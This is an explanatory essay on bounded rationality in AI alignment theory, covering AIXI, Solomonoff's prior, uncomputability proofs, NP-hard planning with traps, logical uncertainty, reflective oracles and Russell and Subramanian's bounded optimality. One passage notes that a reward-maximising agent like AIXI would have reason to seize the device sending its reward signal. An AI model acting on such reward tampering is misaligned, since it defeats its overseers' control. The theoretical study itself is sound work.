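# Bounded rationality and limited computation in AI alignment theory

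## The ideal agent and the assumptions behind it

Bounded rationality is behaviour that is reasonable given limits on computation and information, even if an agent without those limits could do better. It matters to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because much of the field's theory developed around an ideal agent with no such limits. This agent updates its beliefs exactly and always takes the action with the highest expected utility, without using any computing resources. Its best-known formal version is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first presented, under a slightly different name, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

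### Agents, rewards and beliefs

In this theory, an agent is anything that alternately takes actions and receives percepts. A percept consists of an observation and a number called the reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps every possible history to the next action, or to a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns the next percept, possibly at random.

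Utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 3, so the ideal agent prefers it to a certain 2. Hutter's model makes the narrow choice of defining utility as the sum of the rewards. Vanessa Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that an agent could also value things it never observes, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria.

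If an agent's life has no fixed end, its rewards can add up to infinity, and two policies that both earn infinity cannot be ranked. Discounting solves this problem by counting later rewards for less. In the usual form, geometric discounting, the agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, and the first 44 steps contribute about 99 per cent of that total. The agent's effective horizon is the stretch of steps that contributes nearly all of the total.

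If the agent knows its environment completely, nothing remains but calculation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, shows that with finitely many actions, percepts and time steps the agent can go through every possible behaviour and keep the best, and he adds that the unrealistic assumption of a known environment has made everything trivial. The interesting case is the unknown environment, and there the agent needs beliefs. Its prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and its posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayesian updating is the rule that leads from one to the other:

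$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

The new probability of hypothesis $h$ is its old probability, multiplied by the probability of the evidence $e$ if $h$ is true and divided by the probability the agent gave to $e$ overall. Hypotheses that predicted the evidence well gain probability, and the others lose it. If a hypothesis ruled the evidence out, its probability falls to zero and stays there.

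### Building AIXI

Bayes's rule does not specify the agent's initial beliefs. AIXI starts from the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Each hypothesis about the environment is a computer program, and a program $\ell$ bits long has prior weight $2^{-\ell}$. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain these weights in *Embedded Agency* by feeding a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) a program written by coin flips. The chance of flipping a particular string of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. Hutter also credits Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the facts, and William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

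In the second step, AIXI predicts with a mixture, adding up the weights of all the programs that agree with the history so far rather than choosing a single best one. A percept is likely if many short programs of these produce it. Random environments need no separate treatment, because a random environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

The third step is the choice of action. In Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the whole model fits on one line:

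$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, $k$ is the present cycle, $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life, and $U$ is the universal machine. The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each complete course of events, from the first cycle to the last, the rightmost sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that produce exactly those percepts when the agent takes exactly those actions. The percepts include the past ones, so a program that got any of them wrong contributes nothing. The formula multiplies this sum by the total reward from now until the end, which is the square bracket. The alternating sums and maxima then work back from the last cycle to the present, averaging over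 the possible percepts and taking the best action in each cycle, much as a chess program alternates between the two players.

Roughly, the agent chooses the action that leads to the most total reward on average. To calculate that average, it considers every program that fits the past, gives shorter programs more weight, and assumes that it will keep choosing the same way at every later step, using whatever it has learned by then.

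This version has a fixed lifetime and no discounting. Leike's has discounting and can run for ever.

### Three programs and a light

As a toy example, suppose that only three programs are possible. In the first cycle, a green or red light comes on regardless of what the agent does. The agent then presses a button twice, choosing Left or Right each time, and receives a reward for each press.

| Program | Length | Weight | Light | Left pays | Right pays | Share before the light | Share after red |
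|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | green | 1 | 0 | 8/13 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | red | 1 | 0 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | red | 1 | 4 | 1/13 | 1/5 |

The light turns out to be red. Program A predicted green, so it drops out. B and C both predicted red with certainty, so they keep the four-to-one ratio set by their lengths. Their shares rise because the total weight has shrunk.

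With only one press remaining, the agent would choose Left, which gives a reward of 1 for certain, while Right gives 4 with probability 1/5, or 0.8 on average. With two presses remaining, it tries Right first. If C is true, the first press gives 4, and the agent, now knowing that C is true, presses Right again for a total of 8. If B is true, the first press gives nothing, and the agent switches to Left for a total of 1. The average is 1/5 × 8 + 4/5 × 1 = 2.4, compared with 2 for pressing Left twice. An agent that had to choose without seeing the light would press Left both times, because trying Right first would average only about 1.5.

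This agent experiments without being told to, because what it learns may improve its later choices enough to justify the experiment. The formula captures this by placing each later maximum inside the earlier average, so that later choices can depend on earlier findings.

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy in hindsight. In the same example, if B is the true program, the agent collects 1 where pressing Left twice would have brought 2, so its regret is 1. If C is true, its regret is zero. The best choice on average can therefore be the wrong one in the agent's actual world. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, makes this distinction for AIXI, which has the highest expected reward of any agent when the average runs over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but need not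 have the highest reward in any one of them.

Learning theorists usually want a policy to do well in every environment, not only on average. They call a class of environments learnable if some policy's regret grows more slowly than time in every one of them, so that its regret per step approaches zero. The class of all computable environments is not learnable, and Leike repeats an example of Hutter's that shows why. In one environment, action α leads to reward 0 for ever and action β to reward 1 for ever; in the other, the effects are swapped. The agent must choose before it has any evidence, and if it chooses wrongly it loses 1 unit of reward at every step from then on. A situation that the agent can never leave is called a trap.

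### What the ideal takes for granted

The toy case was small enough to do by hand, and that hides how much the general formula demands. With two actions and two possible percepts, each cycle can go four ways, so a life of fifty cycles has $4^{50}$ possible courses, more than $10^{30}$. For every one of them AIXI also needs a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which run for ever without producing anything. No computer can carry this out. Hutter wrote in 2012 that a machine could at least approach AIXI's choice in the limit, by revising its answer until the answer stopped changing. Leike proved that even this is impossible for AIXI proper, though it is possible for a version content to come within some small margin of the best. (Hutter had also described a variant with a time limit.)

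An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. For an input of size $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ needs about $10^{30}$. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as feasible. A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding one may be slow. Fitting lectures into a timetable without clashes is an example. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists.

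None of these distinctions exist for the ideal agent. Hutter observes that unlimited computation would make perfect chess and the hardest problems in NP trivial. It would not make driving a car trivial, because nobody has stated that problem precisely, and he offers AIXI as a way to state it. For a real machine, the distinctions matter even in simple cases. According to Kosoy, once an environment may contain traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard with only a handful of deterministic hypotheses.

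Bayes's rule also makes a less visible assumption, that the agent knows what each hypothesis predicts. To update on the red light, the agent had to know what each program predicted. This is easy for a five-bit program, but for a hypothesis such as "these are the laws of physics and this was the initial state", working out the prediction may be the entire difficulty. The ideal agent does not have to work it out, because it knows every logical consequence of everything it believes, a property called logical omniscience. If it knows the rules of chess, it also knows the outcome of perfect play. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is certain of the exact mathematical description of its universe but unsure of most of what follows from it. This agent has logical uncertainty, meaning that it is unsure of facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not worked out.

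Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, with a prior probability above zero. If the light in the toy case had come on blue, the probabilities of all three programs would have dropped to zero, and Bayes's rule would have required dividing by zero. Leike regards the assumption as a weak one for AIXI, because AIXI's list contains every computable environment. Prediction can do without it. If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, one that uses the universal prior never falls more than $\ell$ bits in total behind any program of $\ell$ bits, whatever the true environment is. The known guarantees about AIXI's actions do require realizability, as Demski and Garrabrant note. AIXI's list leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is not computable and no program on the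 list can describe such a world.

That gap is related to the last assumption, that the agent is separate from its world. In Hutter's model, the agent and environment are two machines joined by a pair of tapes, one for actions and one for percepts, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. Nothing in the environment can read the agent's thoughts, damage its memory or slow it down, and the agent does not have to reason about what it is made of. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. The model suits a program that plays Go but not a robot, whose computer is part of the physical world it acts in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they predict and forecast their own actions along with their percepts. These agents are still idealised in the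 other respects.

Alignment proposals also make idealised assumptions about people and arguments. Some proposals have an AI system infer what a person wants from what the person does, and the simplest mathematical versions assume the person is perfectly rational, always taking the action that best serves their goals. Under this assumption, the system would conclude that a chess beginner who blunders away a queen wanted to lose it. In another proposal, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The basic analysis of debate assumes that both debaters play perfectly, each finding the strongest available reply to anything the other could say, which requires the same kind of search through moves and countermoves as perfect chess.

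### The bounded agent

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and knowledge, and its reasoning can be incomplete or wrong. Its environment can change while it thinks. Because the agent is smaller than its environment, it cannot hold a complete model of that environment, let alone one for every way the environment might be. Every person is a bounded agent, and so is every AI system that anyone has built or could build.

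Suppose such an agent faces the two buttons and has time to run only the two shortest programs before it has to press. It runs A and B, sees red, discards A, and concludes that Left yields 1 and Right yields nothing. It presses Left twice and gets 2. The ideal agent, which also ran C, would have tried Right and averaged 2.4. The bounded agent made no error in what it did work out, and Left was a sensible choice given that it had no time to run C, a five-bit program.

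## Reasons for studying the ideal agent and reasons for giving it up

Much of alignment theory began with unbounded analysis, which means working out what a program would do with more computing power than any physical machine could supply. A theory of safe AI might reasonably begin with bounded agents instead and leave out the ideal agent, since nobody can build it. The usual defence of starting with unbounded analysis comes from computer chess.

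### The argument from chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside it. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, and thought his argument amounted to a mathematical proof. Gears can carry out a calculation, he reasoned, because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but nothing in a chess position determines what the opponent will do next.

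In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backwards to find the best move. The list is finite because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could get through it, so Shannon also described a program that looked a few moves ahead and judged the resulting positions by rules such as counting pieces. It took another 47 years, and several new ideas about searching efficiently, before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Shannon already knew what a chess program had to do. Poe would have needed that knowledge before better gears could help him.

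The argument for studying the ideal agent rests on the premise that if people cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they cannot solve it with less. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be a safe and useful AI even on an unlimited computer. On this view, faster algorithms alone will not solve this problem, and researchers should first look for a solution that assumes unlimited computing power.

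The case for studying ideal agents first rests on the premise that a problem is no harder to solve with unlimited computing power than with limited power. This is true for one program working on a fixed problem, because any program that runs on a small computer also runs on a large one. The premise can fail when somebody else gets the extra power too. Two people who share a short secret key can, as far as anyone knows, hide their messages from an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer, but an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every key. In alignment, the AI system is a second party of this kind. People might be able to control a system of limited ability by means that an unlimited one would defeat, so a failure to find a safe ideal agent would not prove that safe bounded agents are impossible.

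The argument also assumes that an unbounded solution helps us find a bounded one. Chess is a favourable case, because Deep Blue still searched a tree of moves much as Shannon had described.

### Pitfalls, and the ideal as an upper bound

Defenders of unbounded analysis concede that it has dangers. Nobody can run the programs it studies, so mistakes that a test would expose can go unnoticed. Someone could build a theory of chess on the "ideal goodness" of a move, give it a Greek letter, and not notice for years that they have no idea how to calculate it. The proposed safeguard is to require a fully specified program that would run on a large enough computer.

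Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove the difficulty that a solution was meant to address. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that shares its goals. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly before approving or rejecting it. But an agent that can do this must be larger than its successor, and the original question was how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself. The remedy is to state what the solution left out as a new requirement, in this case that the agent must be able to judge its successor without predicting each of the successor's actions.

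AIXI leaves little undefined, which has made it useful to critics as well as admirers. For example, it maximises a reward signal, so it would have reason to seize the device that sends the signal if it could. Before AIXI, nobody could raise this objection to a completely specified agent.

AIXI also serves as an upper bound. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues still used it as the top of a scale on which they place human-level AI and superintelligence. The scale is the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average reward over all computable tasks, weighted towards simpler ones. AIXI maximises this score by definition. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine, and they accept that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

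The top of this scale is more secure than the rest. A task's simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a fixed amount, but Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that no comparable theorem limits the change in an agent's score. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language may matter in practice.

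### AIXI is uncomputable

AIXI can serve as an upper bound but not as a design, because no computer can run it. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Suppose some program acted exactly as AIXI would. Then a computable environment could contain a copy of that program and use it to predict the agent's every action. This environment could give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as predicted, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first time the agent does anything else.

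Because the copy is exact, the agent always acts as predicted and always receives a reward of 0. With enough experience, it learns to expect almost nothing from carrying on. But this environment is computable, so AIXI gave it some positive weight from the start, and that weight has not fallen because the environment has predicted every percept correctly. Doing something unexpected is therefore worth at least that weight on average. Eventually the expected value of carrying on falls below that weight and AIXI must deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the copy predicts AIXI correctly.

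Some uncomputable quantities are closer to computable than others. A quantity is limit computable if a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right value, even though there may be no way to tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal must be at least limit computable to guide practical research. AIXI does not meet this standard, for two reasons.

One reason for giving up the ideal agent is the problem of ties between actions. A machine can only approximate the value of each action. If its estimates for Left and Right start at 0.5001 and 0.4999 and keep changing places as they draw closer together, its choice may never settle. An agent that accepts any action within some margin ε of the best avoids this, because it can settle on either action once the estimates are close enough.

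The other comes from the original definition of AIXI for an endless future, which counts rewards only in worlds that go on forever. Suppose Left gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while Right gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. The original definition favours Right. Leike and Hutter replace it with one that counts a reward whether or not the world ends afterwards. With this change and the margin ε, they obtain a limit-computable version of AIXI.

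That is an improvement, but the guess becomes reliable only at some unknown date, which is little help to an agent that must press a button in the next second. Researchers have also tried limiting the programs on AIXI's list to fast ones. According to Kosoy, this typically produces agents that are computable but still far too slow.

### Planning with traps is NP-hard

Even a bounded agent that considers only a short list of simple hypotheses may be unable to plan perfectly for them. A perfect plan here is a Bayes-optimal one, which has the highest expected reward given the agent's probabilities for its hypotheses. The argument is that real environments contain traps, and finding a Bayes-optimal plan is NP-hard in environments with traps. If no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, as most computer scientists believe, no real agent can plan this way in general.

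The second premise has a fairly short proof. Given a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", the 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause, and this is NP-hard.

The agent could face a world in which it goes through the variables of a 3-SAT formula one by one, choosing True or False for each. Its reward depends on only one clause, and it considers every clause equally likely to be that one. After the last variable, it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever if its choices satisfy that clause, and 0 if they do not. Until then, it observes nothing that could help it choose. If the formula has 100 clauses, the agent has 100 hypotheses, each simple and deterministic. Choices that satisfy 97 clauses give an expected reward of 0.97 per step after the last variable, and only choices that satisfy all 100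 guarantee a reward of 1. A fast method for finding the best plan would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This argument is similar to, but simpler than, a proof in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) about an agent that must use one memoryless policy across many environments. That proof also uses a 1997 theorem by Johan Håstad, which rules out even good approximations. In the world just described, getting any fixed amount above 7/8 of the best possible reward is NP-hard. An agent that tosses a coin for each variable satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time. So in the worst case, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to do noticeably better than tossing coins, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly.

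The problem would not be hard without the trap. If the world started over after each attempt, the agent could choose at random until some set of choices succeeded and then repeat those choices forever. Finding them would take little more than one attempt on average. The number of hypotheses also has to grow with the size of the problem. If the number is fixed at two or three, and the hypotheses are small and deterministic, an agent can find the best plan quickly by tracking the state it would be in under each one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the problem as hard even for a small number of hypotheses, but "small" there means a number that grows polynomially.

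*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows how the difficulty depends on what the agent knows. The results apply to a limited number of steps and to environments small enough to write out in full. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably harder problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

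| What the agent faces | Difficulty of planning |
|---|---|
| One known environment, fully visible | Polynomial time |
| One known environment, partly hidden, with chance only in how it starts | NP-complete |
| One known environment, partly hidden, with chance throughout | PSPACE-complete |
| Several possible environments, visible apart from which one is real, where the worst case counts | PSPACE-complete |

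The agent with 100 clauses belongs in the second row, because the hidden part of its world is which clause counts. The last row has no prior, so it does not describe a Bayesian agent. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies the Bayesian case, in which chance picks the environment once from a known prior. For a broad class of goals over an endless future, it shows how to approximate the best achievable result to any precision with polynomial memory, provided the input spells out the probabilities in a sufficiently long form. No algorithm solves the endless version for partly hidden environments in general.

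These are worst-case results, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do much better in practice. In small, observable environments without traps, efficient algorithms approach Bayes-optimal behaviour. But real life contains traps, such as cliffs, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes it as a wide open question what an agent should do where there may be traps.

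Some hardness results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than the difficulty of NP. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So 3-SAT is easier than researchers had assumed, but a subexponential algorithm can still be very slow. An algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps for $n$ variables would have refuted the hypothesis, but it would need about $10^{30}$ steps for 10,000 variables.

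We still don't know whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is the P versus NP question. NP-hardness is therefore still evidence that a problem is infeasible, though we can infer less from it than before about how quickly the running time must grow. Planners may not gain much, because translating the problem in the second row into 3-SAT can add so many variables that it cancels the speedup.

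### Real agents do not know all that follows from their beliefs

Even a real agent that does no planning has trouble with Bayes's rule, because it often has not worked out what its hypotheses predict.

The $10^{30}$th decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π, so the ideal agent gives probability 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the other nine. A person betting on it would sensibly give each digit probability 1/10. By the ideal standard that answer is inconsistent, and so is being 99 per cent sure of a digit chosen at random. The standard cannot rank these two answers. It also cannot determine how long to calculate before betting, because calculation takes the ideal agent no time. A theory of bounded agents has to do both, starting with probabilities for facts that the agent has not yet worked out.

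Logical omniscience may be harder to defend as a simplification than ignoring friction. Engineers can make friction small, but it is less clear that more computing power brings a real agent close to omniscience, because a more powerful agent also faces harder questions, including what equally powerful agents will do.

### An agent inside its world

An agent's memory of $n$ bits can be in at most $2^n$ states. A world that contains the agent and enough else can be in more states than that, so the agent cannot represent each one differently. The agent can still know the laws of its world, which may be short, and a program can even contain its own complete source code. The agent runs into trouble when it uses this knowledge to predict itself, or to predict someone who is predicting it. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by exact simulation, neither simulation finishes.

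Game theorists met the same difficulty in repeated games. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability to the strategies the other players really use. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players have such beliefs, know the game, and each play the best response to their beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

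*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which adding one strategy to a class means that the class no longer contains every best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. In the example they play repeatedly, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the class is closed. It is no longer closed if it also includes the strategy of copying the other player's last move. Two AIXIs have the same problem on the largest scale, because neither is in the other's list of environments.

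Leike and colleagues solve it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. This risks a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output whichever the oracle calls less likely, so either definite answer would be false. The definition avoids this by requiring a correct answer only when the true probability is above or below $p$. When it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. In this example the oracle tosses a fair coin, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition allows a random answer.

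With such an oracle, agents can form beliefs over a class that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of agents like themselves. Unlike AIXI, the oracle is limit computable.

A grain of truth is not enough for good play when the agents do not know what game they are in. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe a game in which the first player endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. Both could easily do better. But each started out believing it highly probable that any departure from its routine would lead to a reward of 0 forever, so neither tries anything else and finds out that this is false.

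Thompson sampling avoids this. An agent that uses it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents approach equilibrium in any computable environment, known or unknown. The guarantee compares an agent with the best it could do from its current position, so it also holds for an agent whose exploration has led it into a trap. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

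Kosoy raises a more basic objection in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Many different reflective oracles exist, and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as if someone had designed them together. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle can consistently predict that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right. If one driver consults the first oracle and the other consults the second, they collide, although each has reasoned without error. Wyeth and colleagues themselves describe the oracle as selecting a solution that is common knowledge among the players, but for agents from different designers, that common knowledge is a large part of what needs explaining.

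Embedded universal predictive intelligence, a framework that Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the repair. Its agents also predict their own actions, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, a standard agent treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. An embedded agent expects the copy to choose as it does, so it can prefer to cooperate. This expectation comes from the agent's prior, which favours short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

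These agents can model themselves and one another, which AIXI cannot. But their grain of truth comes from a reflective oracle, so Kosoy's objection also applies to them, and they still plan and update without any limit on computation.

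## Choosing the best program for a given machine

A theory of real agents can start from the machine instead of repairing the ideal agent. The designer fixes the machine's speed and memory and the environments it will work in, then asks which program would do best. An agent that runs this program is bounded-optimal. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined this idea precisely in the 1990s, after the economist Herbert Simon and the statistician I. J. Good had each tried to define sensible behaviour for someone with limited time to think.

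### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

Simon introduced the phrase "bounded rationality" in the 1950s while arguing against economists' assumption that people choose perfectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace that assumption with an account of behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, or setting an aspiration level in advance and taking the first option that reaches it. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least £300,000, without estimating the chance of a better one.

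Satisficing still appeals to people who study working AI systems. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) applies it to AI agents built on language models. These agents cannot compute the best policy over all possible futures, so they settle for a course of action that looks adequate. He suggests judging an agent's decisions in light of the time, information and resources it had when it made them.

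How well the seller does then depends on the aspiration level. If offers of £350,000 are common, the seller has set it too low, and at £500,000 the house may never sell. Economists could calculate the best level for certain problems but, as Russell and Subramanian point out, held the rest of the agent's design fixed. The economists did not ask whether a different procedure, such as collecting offers for a month and taking the highest, would do better.

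In 1971 Good proposed type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. A type II chess player examines only the lines of play that are worth the time. Russell later developed a practical version, rational meta-reasoning. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) describes an agent that does whichever computations it expects to improve its final decision fastest. In chess, the agent does not work out how to win after a stupid reply, because the opponent is unlikely to make one.

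Deciding what to think about also takes time. Finding the best set of lines to examine can take longer than finding a good move, and an agent that deliberated about how to limit this time would spend more time doing so. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by having the designer choose the whole program beforehand, including how it deliberates. They compare four standards that a designer might aim for.

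| Standard | What has to be the best possible | Can a real agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Every action, at the moment it is due | Only in trivial environments, because choosing takes time |
| Calculative rationality | The answer the agent eventually reaches, judged by the situation when it started thinking | Yes, but a chess program might take $10^{50}$ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality (Good's type II) | The computations and the action, for each decision | Seldom, because choosing the computations takes time too |
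| Bounded optimality | The program, for a given machine and set of environments | Yes, by definition |

Metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide when the designer builds an agent for a single decision in a single situation. They differ when one program has to handle many decisions, because the program cannot redesign itself for each one.

### The definition

An agent function is a policy that also covers the moments when the agent does nothing because it is still thinking. A machine $M$ with finite memory can run only a finite set of programs, $\mathcal{L}_M$, each of which produces an agent function. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible on $M$ if one of these programs produces it. Feasibility is stricter than computability because the program must produce the right output on time, not just eventually.

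Let $V(p, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility of running program $p$ on machine $M$, averaged over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with whatever probabilities the designer gives them. The bounded-optimal program is

$$p_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(p, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The ideal agent maximises the same quantity over all agent functions, feasible or not. Usually no existing machine can implement its function, because no program can work out the best action before the next percept arrives. Suppose a personal computer has to play chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. Shannon's exhaustive program would find a perfect move in every position, but only long after it had run out of time. Its function from positions to moves is ideal, but its agent function also includes the time it spends doing nothing while it computes, so it loses every game.

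If that computer has 8 megabytes of memory, or $2^{26}$ bits, it can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. This number has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, so at least one program has the highest expected score. Russell considers this the main advantage of the definition, because the problem of finding the best program for a given machine always has a solution, unlike the problem of achieving perfect rationality.

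He also concludes, as neither Simon nor Good had, that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded agent. Asking for the rational action amounts to asking what to do when one cannot calculate what to do. One can only ask which program does best on average. A single bad move therefore does not prove that a program is bad, since even the best program for a small machine will make some.

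### Three rules and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that has three rules for choosing an action. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation.

| Rule | Quality | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| $r_2$ | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| $r_3$ | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

A program is a list of rules to run in order. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. When it arrives, the agent follows the best recommendation it has so far, or gets nothing if no rule has finished.

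Suppose the program runs $r_1$ and then $r_2$. With probability 0.2 the deadline comes before $r_1$ finishes, and the agent gets nothing. With probability 0.5 it comes between 2 and 7 seconds, when only $r_1$ has finished, and with probability 0.3 it comes after both have finished. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running $r_2$ alone also gives 0.25, and no program gives more. The rule $r_3$ has the highest quality, but it finishes in time with probability only 0.3, so running it alone gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The ideal agent would have $r_3$'s answer immediately and get 0.7 every time.

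If the agent knew when the deadline would fall, it would need only one rule, the best that could finish in time. When the deadline is uncertain, the agent has a reason to run a quick rule first as a fallback. With these numbers, the value gained from the fallback exactly equals the value lost to the delay, so running $r_2$ alone does equally well. If $r_1$ took 1 second instead of 2, running it first would raise the value to 0.30.

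The example also shows why the designer, rather than the agent, should choose which rules to run. An agent that spent the first three seconds of each episode working this out would finish $r_1$ at 5 seconds or $r_2$ at 8, and could get at most 0.1. The designer can do the same calculation once, before any episode starts.

In a simulation, Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a machine that reads postcodes and has to route or reject each letter before the next one arrives. The rules were neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best working speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware. The advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly. The simulation assumed a formula for how accuracy improves with running time, so the exact figure matters less than the finding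 that a sequence did better.

### A machine four times faster

Strict bounded optimality is fragile. A slightly faster machine, or a different pattern of deadlines, can change which program is best. Computer scientists have a standard remedy for this when they compare algorithms, which is to ignore constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian adapt it. A program $p$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant $k$ such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

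$$V^*(p, kM, n) \;\geq\; V^*(p', M, n) \quad \text{for every rival program } p'$$

Here $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster, and $V^*$ is the worst result over environments of complexity $n$. The same $k$ has to work against every rival program. Roughly, a program meets this standard if running it on a faster machine would fix anything wrong with it.

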